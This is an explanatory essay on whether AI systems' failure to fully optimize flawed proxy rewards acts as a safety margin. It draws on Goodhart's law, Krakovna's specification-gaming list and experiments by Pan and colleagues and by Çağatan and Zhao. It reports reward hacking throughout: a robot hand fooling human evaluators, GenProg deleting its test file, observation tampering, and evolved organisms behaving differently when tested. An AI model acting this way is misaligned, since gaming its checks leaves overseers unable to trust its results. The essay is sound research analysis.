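# Can a model's failure to fully optimize a flawed objective act as a safety margin?

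## The claim, and what would make it true

Designers train most AI systems to raise a score, such as points in a game, ratings from human judges, or the number of tests a program passes. The score stands in for something the designers care about but cannot fully write down. Trained systems rarely reach the highest possible score, because training runs end, search covers only some of the possibilities, and a model may lack the skill to carry out the best-scoring strategy. The claim is that this failure protects people, because a system that only partly optimizes a flawed objective does less damage than one that fully optimizes it. The worry is that this protection depends on the systems' limitations and will disappear as they grow more capable.

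Four terms make the claim easier to test. The *true objective* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy objective*, or proxy reward, is the measurable stand-in they use to train or select the system. The *shortfall* is the highest attainable proxy score minus the score the system reaches. The *safety margin* is the harm a system would cause if it fully optimized the proxy, minus the harm the actual system causes.

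Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the problem of flawed objectives in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a machine that learns to wage nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, he wrote, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could likewise bankrupt its owner before he realized he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener worried most about speed, because a fast machine can finish before its operators understand what it is doing. He thought Victorian machines were far less hazardous because they supplied power but did no thinking.

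Four years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener argued that an inadequate view of human purpose had been fairly harmless in the past only because people's technical abilities were limited: "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". He expected the penalties for errors of foresight to grow enormously as automation spread. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a modern version of this argument, in which random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence.

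### A small example

Suppose a hospital asks a planning system to cut waiting times. The hospital wants healthier patients, but it can only measure the average wait recorded in its computer. Three plans are possible.

| Plan | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the rota as it is | 2 | 1 |
| Move doctors to the busiest hours | 6 | 7 |
| Register patients only once a doctor is free | 10 | −8 |

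A weak searcher that considers only the two rota plans will move the doctors. A full optimizer considers every plan and changes the registration rule, so the recorded wait falls to zero while sick people queue outside, uncounted. The weak searcher's shortfall on the flawed objective is 10 − 6 = 4. Its safety margin is the difference between the two true scores, 7 − (−8) = 15.

A larger shortfall does not always mean a larger margin. A still weaker system that leaves the rota alone has a shortfall of 8, twice as large, but a margin of only 9. And if the registration plan were good for patients, with a true score of 9, the system that moved the doctors would have a margin of −2, so falling short would have left the hospital worse off without protecting anyone.

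Choosing the registration plan is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that defeats the true objective. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues gave a formal test that compares policies, the rules (usually neural networks) by which systems choose their actions. They count a proxy as hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is truly better. The hospital's proxy is hackable, yet the weak searcher did well with it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general point that a proxy being hackable does not settle whether the policy produced by training will be beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore defines the failure as a process in which optimization makes high-scoring outputs more likely while their true quality declines. On that account, a high proxy score does go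 with true quality early in training.

How long the good phase lasts depends on where the system starts. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. To people, letting both trains run straight is worth 0.9, diverting one is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash, worth 0. The agent has the same values, except that it rates the crash at 1.0. The paper represents optimizing power with a parameter, k. In one version, the optimizer multiplies each state's starting probability by e raised to k times the agent's value for that state, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the three non-crash states start out equally likely, this rule gives the following expected human value.

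| Optimizing power k | Crash 25% likely at the start | Crash 1% likely at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Both columns approach zero as k grows, so a weaker optimizer always has some margin over a full one. But optimization helps only where the crash starts out rare, and then only up to a point. Cross and colleagues also prove that if people regard no state of a finite world as perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough to allow a proxy that drives human value to its minimum. Their theorem covers the limit of unbounded power and doesn't specify the power at which the decline begins, which anyone relying on a margin would need to know.

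### Why systems fall short

There are at least four reasons, and greater capability acts differently on each.

The search may never find the exploit. If one candidate plan in a million is a registration trick, a system that samples 1,000 plans at random will miss it 99.9% of the time. A system that samples a million will miss it 37% of the time, and one that samples ten million will miss it less than 0.005% of the time. The first thousand plans may contain no sign that the exploit exists.

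The model may also lack capacity. A network too small to represent a long, precisely timed sequence of moves cannot carry out an exploit that depends on it, even if the network finds the opening steps by chance. More training does not help such a network much, though a larger network might succeed.

Designers can limit how far a system optimizes a flawed objective by ending training when an independent measure of quality starts to fall, or by capping how far the system may depart from its original behaviour. Quantilizers are agents that limit their own optimization by choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of ordinary actions.

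Finally, training may instil a learned heuristic, a habit that earned reward in the past and need not aim at reward. A scheduling system might have picked up the habit of sending doctors wherever queues form. It could go on doing so with the registration trick in plain view, because nothing in it searches for high scores as such. Whether more capable systems keep such habits is a matter of dispute. (A habit can also go wrong by itself in new surroundings, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization.)

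Stopping early is an imposed limit, while failed search, missing capacity and learned heuristics are normally accidental shortfalls. The distinction depends more on intent than on mechanism, since a designer who picks a small model for safety has imposed a limit on capacity.

Ignorance can also produce an accidental shortfall. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses a thought experiment to show how such a shortfall might end. Programmers tell an AI that human values are whatever a certain formula extracts from human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence about the formula and avoids what they warn against. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that the formula recommends feeding people heroin. It then no longer treats shouts of "stop!" as evidence about the formula. The formula was wrong from the beginning,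 but the AI's uncertainty had kept it away from actions where the error mattered.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart described the same difficulty in monetary policy in 1975, when he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms now called Goodhart's law and point out that their importance depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. AI researchers call this power optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training, search or repeated sampling selects for high proxy scores. Whether incomplete optimization helps depends a good deal on which of the four mechanisms is involved.

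In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for high proxy scores also selects for lucky errors. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, an option with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true score of 2, and an option with a proxy score of 6 has an expected true score of 3. The proxy overstates the true score by a growing amount, but the strongest optimizer still gets the best expected outcome, and optimizing less only lowers the expected true score. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that this is Goodhart's law at all. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the shared finding of this literature as a gap between proxy and truth that widens with pressure. The regressional case complicates that summary, because the true score can rise while the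 gap widens.

When some estimates have much larger errors than others, wider search can do harm, and a system that considers fewer options can be safer. Arbital gives an example with five actions truly worth 10, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2, and five actions truly worth −20, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 100. An optimizer that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about 38% of the time if it compares one action of each kind, and about 90% of the time if it compares all ten.

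Extremal Goodhart is the variant in which the relation between proxy and goal holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Suppose the true score is x − 0.01x³, but the designers have seen only values of x between 0 and 2 and use x as the proxy. At x = 2 the true score is 1.92, close to the proxy's value of 2. At 10 the true score is 0, and at 20 it is −60. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, and distinguish it from a change of regime, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register and the readings no longer track the damage. A system too weak to leave the familiar range avoids both problems, so the claim applies most naturally to extremal Goodhart.

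Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching students anything. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a software example: tests usually accompany careful development, but a language model can write tests that pass without it. Weak optimization provides a safety margin here only while the system cannot tamper with the measure or finds tampering harder than doing the work, because even a weak optimizer will find tampering when it is the easy option.

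In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the choice of measure. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. With AI, the other agent might be the trained system itself. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a capable enough agent will go beyond gaming a fixed evaluation and start producing work that is harder to evaluate. If so, designers could infer little about the new situation from a margin they measured with the old evaluation.

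### Measuring how far a system has moved

Designers who want to keep a system inside the familiar range need a measure of distance from it. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the system's current behaviour and its base policy, the reference behaviour from which optimization starts. If the base policy gives outcome x the probability q(x) and the optimized policy gives it p(x), then

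D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log₂( p(x) / q(x) ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. dit's software documentation page *Kullback-Leibler Divergence* describes it as the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes from the new distribution, p, in a code suited to the old one, q.

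Suppose the base policy is a fair coin and the optimized policy is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats if we use natural logarithms. Two identical coins have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two coins gives a different value, 0.737 bits. If the optimized policy gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the base policy, the divergence is infinite.

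A cap on KL divergence is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because KL divergence is an average. Suppose a disastrous action has a probability of one in a million under the base policy, and optimization raises this to one in a hundred without changing the relative probabilities of the other actions. The disaster is now ten thousand times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of what it took to bias the coin.

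### What engineers ask of a margin

Engineers require more than survival before they say a design has a safety margin. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets on the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986. The rings were not designed to erode, but on an earlier flight hot gas had eroded one a third of its radius deep. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official inquiry, rejected this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He compared the ring to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unforeseen loads and flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor.

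So a safety margin needs a known size. The one-third figure came from one flight, and nobody understood why erosion was deeper on some flights than on others. Similarly, if an AI system has not yet found an exploit, that gives us little idea how much more search it would need to find one.

The margin also has to persist as conditions change. Feynman describes cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines, which apparently took about twice as long to form at 104% of rated power as at 109%. NASA planned to use the higher setting for heavier payloads, so a blade life established at the lower setting would no longer apply. AI developers make each new model better at optimizing, usually on purpose, so a margin found in one model may not hold in the next.

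There should also be warning before the margin runs out. The O-rings gave warning when they eroded and gas leaked past them, but officials took each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. An AI system may give less warning. In the record left by the hospital's weak searcher, the proxy score and the true score rise together, with no visible sign of a problem. Wiener similarly thought that fail-safe devices were useful against a danger people understood but had very little value against one nobody had recognized.

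An imposed limit is more likely to meet these requirements than an accidental shortfall because someone chose its size, but it can still fail if the designers set it without knowing where the exploits begin. Researchers can also measure an accidental shortfall by training stronger versions of the system in a contained setting and watching for the point where the true score starts to fall. So a shortfall's origin does not settle whether it acts as a safety margin. Each case needs evidence of what harm the shortfall prevented, what happened when optimization grew stronger, and whether there was any warning before the protection failed.

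## Catalogued exploits, many found by weak optimizers

Since April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of AI systems that exploited flawed objectives. The list covers specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one entry, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

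Krakovna started the list with about 30 examples, mostly from other people's lists. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and Krakovna edits the descriptions and leaves out behaviour that was merely surprising. The list had around 60 entries by April 2020. An undated copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, the latest from 2021, so the current version may be longer.

It can be hard to tell an exploit from a solution that is merely surprising. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to distinguish flipping the Lego block from move 37, the unexpected move that helped DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One entry describes an evolved circuit that worked only because of a logic gate that was not connected to the rest of the circuit. The designers got a working circuit, so it is debatable whether anything went wrong.

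### Four exploits and the capability they needed

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players normally try to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earned reward. The proxy was the game's score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average.

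The agent needed some skill to bring the boat back just as the targets reappeared, but little planning, because each target gave points immediately. OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, and the main harm was that a benchmark for racing ability had measured something else. OpenAI did not report how a weaker agent would have steered or what the highest possible score was, so we can't tell how far the agent fell short of the optimum or whether falling further short would have helped.

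Krakovna and colleagues blame the loop on reward shaping, which rewards an agent for intermediate steps. A safer kind of shaping gives every state s a value φ(s) and rewards the agent by γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If γ is 1, these rewards add up to zero around any closed loop. For example, if φ is minus the distance to the finish, a boat earns 1 for moving from five lengths away to four and loses 1 for drifting back to five. A bicycle-riding agent from 1998 received rewards for progress towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

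The second exploit needed even less skill. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without a hand-written reward. People compared pairs of short clips and picked the better one. Their choices trained a reward predictor, which in turn trained the agent (DeepMind, 2017), so the proxy was a prediction of what people would approve of. In one task, a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Instead, it placed itself between the camera and the ball, so it only looked as if it had grasped it (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*).

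The hand only had to find a position that looked like a grasp and stay there, which is easier than closing its fingers around a ball and requires no notion of deceiving people. Evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so training made the pose more common. The developers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, and nobody was harmed. DeepMind had described the human evaluator as a safeguard who could spot and correct undesired behaviour, but here the evaluators' approval reinforced it.

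Evolutionary search needs no understanding of the task. It generates many candidate programs, scores them, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. In a 1998 experiment on simulated aircraft landings, it produced a program that exploited overflow, the error that occurs when a number is too large for the space a computer has reserved for it. For example, a counter that goes up to 255 and then restarts at 0 would record 256 as 0. The program created forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero, and it got a perfect score. Real forces of that size could have wrecked an aircraft.

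*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts, including many cases of this kind, some of which exposed bugs the programmers had not known about. In 1994, for instance, virtual creatures evolved a twitch that accumulated simulator errors and let them travel at unrealistic speeds. Evolution could have reached that exploit gradually, since a slightly better twitch would carry a creature slightly further. The overflow probably could not be reached this way. Forces just below the limit would have scored badly, so some candidate had to jump past it by chance.

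OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents needed much more training. Two teams played in a simulated space with boxes and ramps. They were rewarded for hiding or for finding the hiders, but not for touching the objects. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that after about 25 million games the hiders learned to use objects to change their surroundings. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over obstacles. Later still, seekers learned to "surf". Agents moved by applying force to themselves, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Other agents used the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area.

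Here limited training did prevent an exploit. A researcher who stopped at 25 million games would have seen the agents build but not surf, and the scale of training was critical to how far they progressed. Surfing was harmless anyway, since it only made simulated hiders lose their game. Summary statistics would have given little warning of it, because total box movement rose only slightly when surfing began, although the behaviour was obvious on video.

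### Easy exploits and limited reach

Krakovna and colleagues give the standard argument for why weakness might protect, which is that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one misses, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer intended. Hide-and-seek fits this argument. The other three cases fit it less well, because the exploit took little planning or understanding, and in the robot hand's case it was easier than the task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that simple algorithms found such behaviours "more or less by accident". As with causal Goodhart, whether weakness protects depends on how hard the exploit is compared with the intended task. When the exploit is easier, a weak optimizer may find only the exploit, and it may take a stronger one to do the task.

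Blind search has even defeated a limit that a researcher imposed on purpose. In an experiment with self-copying digital organisms, the researcher tried to limit their replication rate by measuring each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleting it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms could not plan, but they evolved not to replicate in the test environment while still replicating quickly outside it. When the researcher randomized the test inputs, they evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Judging by the test results alone, the limit would have appeared to be working until the researcher investigated.

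Weak optimization does not generally protect against reward hacking. Almost none of the catalogued exploits hurt anyone, because the agents could affect little beyond a game or simulator. The CoastRunners boat optimized its proxy well enough to beat human players and did no damage outside the game, but a perfect optimizer of the same score could not have done any either. Imperfect optimization therefore added about zero safety margin, and we cannot learn from this case how much it would limit harm in a system that could affect more of the world.

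In some entries, the optimizer had slightly more access to its surroundings. GenProg, which repairs software by evolutionary search, had to make a faulty program's output match the correct answers in a stored file. It deleted the file and made the program output nothing. The researchers lost only a test file because the search had access to nothing more valuable. Coding agents that work on real computers are not limited in this way, as later cases show.

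### What a list of discoveries leaves out

People submit exploits to the list, but not the training runs in which nothing odd happened, and nobody knows how many of those there were. If 62 exploits came from 1,000 runs, the rate would be 6.2%. If they came from a million, it would be 0.0062%. The list is equally compatible with both rates, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a new system is to find an exploit.

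The catalogue can't show whether some methods are more prone to reward hacking than others, either. About 25 of its 62 entries involve evolutionary or genetic search, but 14 of those came through *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which collected anecdotes from evolution researchers. A similar collection from another field might have changed the proportions.

The list is also biased towards exploits that are easy to see, such as a boat on fire or a creature that clips through a wall. People may never notice an agent that scores a little too well for a subtle reason. The list seldom records how a weaker version of the same agent behaved, and testing the safety-margin claim requires that comparison. To make it, researchers have to build an environment where they know the true score, and then vary the training or the model.

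### Two experiments in small grids

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built such an environment for a simulated cleaning robot. It has 25 cells, including four with dirt and one with a disposal bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a cheap sensor that counts cells that do not look dirty, up to 24. The true reward counts pieces of dirt that reach the bin. Osei first wrote two fixed policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while the policy that always delivered it to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6.

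Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a standard kind of neural network that learns to predict the future reward of each action. It had two hidden layers of 128 units, which is tiny by current standards. After 500 episodes it scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, even though training included a small reward for moving towards the bin while carrying dirt. Osei reports two exploits: covering dirt, and picking it up without ever delivering it. Osei's accounts of the final run describe only covering, in two cells, but a rise from 20 clean-looking cells to 23 requires three changes. A piece of dirt that the robot picked up and kept would explain the third.

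Even a network this small could find the rug because random actions often lead to it. The robot has six actions, so if it stands on dirt and acts at random, it covers the dirt one time in six. If the bin is three cells away in a straight line, the shortest way to deliver the dirt is to vacuum, move three times and vacuum again to empty the load. Random actions produce that sequence one time in 7,776 (6⁵). Counting longer routes improves those odds a bit, but the rug remains far easier to find. When Osei penalized both exploits and added demonstrations of proper cleaning, the robot delivered two pieces of dirt and covered none. Its proxy score was again 23, so someone watching only the sensor could not have told the two robots apart.

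That experiment used one small network on one fixed layout. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) compared models of several sizes. It adapted *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments from 2017, into text for language models. Each environment gives the agent a measured reward and keeps a hidden one that reflects what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and tested larger models without training them on the tasks.

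In an environment called Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut always lowers the hidden reward but brings a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. Boat Race is a miniature CoastRunners in which arrow tiles reward an agent for crossing them in the right direction, so the agent can step back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps.

| Environment and model size | Measured reward, before → after | Hidden reward, before → after |
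|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 → about 40 | −62.5 → about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |

(One of the three 7-billion runs on Absent Supervisor stalled and is not in the table, and the 14-billion runs ended before training had fully settled.)

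Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training widened the gap between the two rewards without improving hidden performance. The gap did widen, but these figures show that hidden reward also rose. Before training, the models scored about as badly as an agent that wanders until time runs out. The trained 14-billion-parameter model came close to the highest possible measured reward on Absent Supervisor, so it can stand in for a full optimizer. Compared with it, the untrained model had a safety margin of −62.5 − 25 = −87.5, so its incompetence made things worse. But the hidden reward penalizes wasted time as well as use of the shortcut, and a designer who cared only about the shortcut might judge the two models differently.

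The Boat Race results are harder to reconcile with the idea that exploits come from too much optimization. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training on the task, completed laps and got a measured reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The trained models settled on an exploit, stepping back and forth for a measured reward of 22, even though the intended behaviour earned at least as much measured reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models being competent enough to spot the nearest reward immediately, so they never tried a full lap. In Absent Supervisor, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

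Another environment, Tomato Watering, fits the safety-margin claim better. An agent there can tamper with its own observations so that every plant looks watered. GPT-5-mini got a measured reward of 13.3 but a hidden reward of only 3.4, which suggests it tampered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.0 on both, so it watered more tomatoes despite its lower measured reward. Both models were far below the best possible hidden reward of about 15.

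Qwen3-235B-Thinking looked safest in a test involving an off-switch. A tile on the way to the goal may shut the agent down, and the hidden reward favours agents that do not avoid it. The model's hidden reward was 41, about the maximum, while its measured reward was −2. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. It walked straight in, and after the shutdown it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Like the AI in Arbital's thought experiment, it was safe because of something it did not know. Çağatan and Zhao discovered this by reading individual runs, as the hidden reward alone gave no sign of it. They do not report testing whether the model would still walk into the tile once it understood what the tile did.

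## Simulated control tasks: larger policies, lower true reward

The catalogue rarely records how a weaker agent behaved on the same task. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiment to make this comparison. They wrote nine proxy rewards across four simulated tasks, with each proxy differing from the true reward in a known way, and trained agents of varying capability on each proxy. They had also defined the true reward, so they could score every agent on both it and the proxy.

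### Four tasks and nine proxies

In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. It sees the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind. One version has a motorway on-ramp, and another has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. In the COVID task, the agent tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it doses insulin every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

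The proxies were wrong in three ways. Some covered the right considerations but weighted them badly, for example by hardly penalizing harsh acceleration. Others used a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commute time. One measured speed only near the merge, so congestion elsewhere did not count.

Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the range of policies effectively open to the agent. They varied it mainly by enlarging the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. As checks, they also varied the length of training in Riverraid, the precision of the agent's actions in traffic, and the quality of its observations in the COVID task.

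### A car that never merges

On the merge road, the designers want short commutes and gentle acceleration, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. The agent controls cars on the ramp. When one merges, the cars behind it on the motorway slow down a little, and the motorway has far more cars than the ramp.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. The motorway cars then never had to brake for merging traffic, so average speed went up. But the average commute got much worse, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

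An invented example shows how both things can happen at once. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to travel. If the ramp car merges, it drives at 20 metres per second and the others drive at 24. If it stops, the others drive at 28.

| Average over 20 cars | Car merges | Car still on the ramp after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 23.8 m/s | 26.6 m/s |
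| Commute time | 42 s | at least 64 s |

One stopped car can lower the average speed only so far, because its speed cannot fall below zero, but its commute time has no upper limit. Every extra minute it waits on the ramp adds three seconds to the average commute across all 20 cars. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) simulated typical human driving and found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes. They note that human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. The agent's behavior is therefore an example of extremal Goodhart, since it scores highly in a situation that ordinary driving almost never produces.

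It is less clear why the small networks missed the exploit. Even a network with a handful of weights can represent a policy of constant braking, so they probably did not lack the capacity for it. Perhaps training first settled on merging and never moved away from it. If so, the protection came from training's failure to find the exploit, and a better training method might remove it even without a larger network.

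### Five falls in nine

| Task | Proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Hardly penalizes acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Hardly penalizes lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes, suddenly |
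| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Survival with few shots in place of points | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes, without a sudden shift |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, once the network reached a certain size, the proxy score quickly rose, the true reward quickly fell, and the agent's behavior usually changed visibly. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

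Two of the five drops in true reward depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the COVID task, the larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before many people were in intensive care. That kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this policy as a failure because strict restrictions with few visible infections may cause unrest, but a health official might well prefer it.

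In the glucose task, the proxy is a medical measure of risk, and the true reward depends on what treatment costs a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the prevented visits saved, so the patient was healthier but spent more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues reused this task with the roles reversed, making health the true objective and using a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin.

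Most of the proxies that caused no fall in true reward were close to it. If a proxy measures the right things but weights them somewhat wrongly, the policy that scores best on it may still be good. Pan and colleagues report no reward hacking in pairs where the proxy and true reward were highly correlated.

The "pacifist" proxy in Riverraid worked, although it seems to conflict with the true reward. It rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score, which players usually raise by shooting. But the game also gives points for passing checkpoints. Larger networks steered better, so they shot less, survived much longer and passed more checkpoints. The smaller networks' failure to optimize the proxy as fully therefore provided no safety margin.

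Some agents found another way to survive, using a simulator bug that could freeze the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running. A frozen plane gets a high pacifist score but passes no checkpoints. If freezing scores better than flying, a full optimizer of this proxy would freeze every time. The "No" in the table therefore applies only to the networks that Pan and colleagues trained, and the proxy could still fail under stronger optimization.

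The tally depends on how one makes an agent stronger. With the other Riverraid proxy, true reward did not fall as the network grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, true reward rose along with the proxy for a while and then fell. Counting that result would make the tally six of nine.

### Little warning from the score

The tests on actions and observations are the most worrying part of the experiment for anyone relying on a safety margin. Pan and colleagues made the traffic agent less precise by rounding its chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of one metre per second squared, a choice of 0.3 becomes 0. As they made the step smaller, the proxy score stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

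In the COVID task, the researchers gave the agent better information by testing more of the population at random. The proxy score again hardly changed, and the true reward ended slightly lower.

In both checks, the agents scored about the same on the proxy, so the shortfall hardly changed, but the safety margin shrank. A developer who watched only the proxy would have had no reason to prefer the less precise agent. At the transitions in network size, however, the proxy score jumps. A cautious developer could treat an unexplained jump as a reason to look at what the agent is doing, although most developers would be pleased to see it.

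Checking beforehand that the proxy correlates with the true reward would not have helped much either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs, for agents early in training and for fully trained ones. It was lower after training but usually still high, even for proxies that agents were exploiting. Only the merge task with the speed proxy had a negative correlation.

They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Each detector compared a policy with a trusted one, a small or medium network that behaved acceptably, by measuring how differently the two would act in the same situations. This makes the weaker network's shortfall useful, because its behaviour becomes the standard for what is normal. One of the difference measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averages the two policies' KL divergences from the midpoint between them.

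Pan and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would give a randomly chosen bad policy a higher distance than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. The detector based on average Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 89% on the bottleneck road but 45% on the COVID task. It scored only 53% on the merge road with the speed proxy, although a person watching would immediately notice a car parked on the ramp. A detector based on the range of the Hellinger distance scored 88% on the COVID task but 57% on the merge road when the proxy was speed near the merge. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and a developer would not know beforehand which detector to trust.

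### Why a larger set of policies makes a proxy hackable

The small and large networks had the same proxy. The difference lay in the policies that training could reach. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, apply their test for hackable proxies to a particular set of available policies. In symbols, let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The proxy is hackable on a set if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

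J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable on that set, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can never lower the true reward. A proxy passes this test trivially if it gives every policy the same score or ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other proxy can pass.

Suppose a car at the ramp has three options, and the proxy counts only prompt merges.

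| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Merge promptly | 10 | 1 |
| Wait, then merge | 6 | 0 |
| Never merge | 0 | 0 |

The proxy is unhackable on these three policies because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it gives waiting and never merging the same score.

If the car can choose at random, it can merge promptly 30% of the time and otherwise never merge. This policy has a true reward of 3 and a proxy reward of 0.3, while waiting has a true reward of 6 and a proxy reward of 0. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, so it has become hackable even though its definition hasn't changed.

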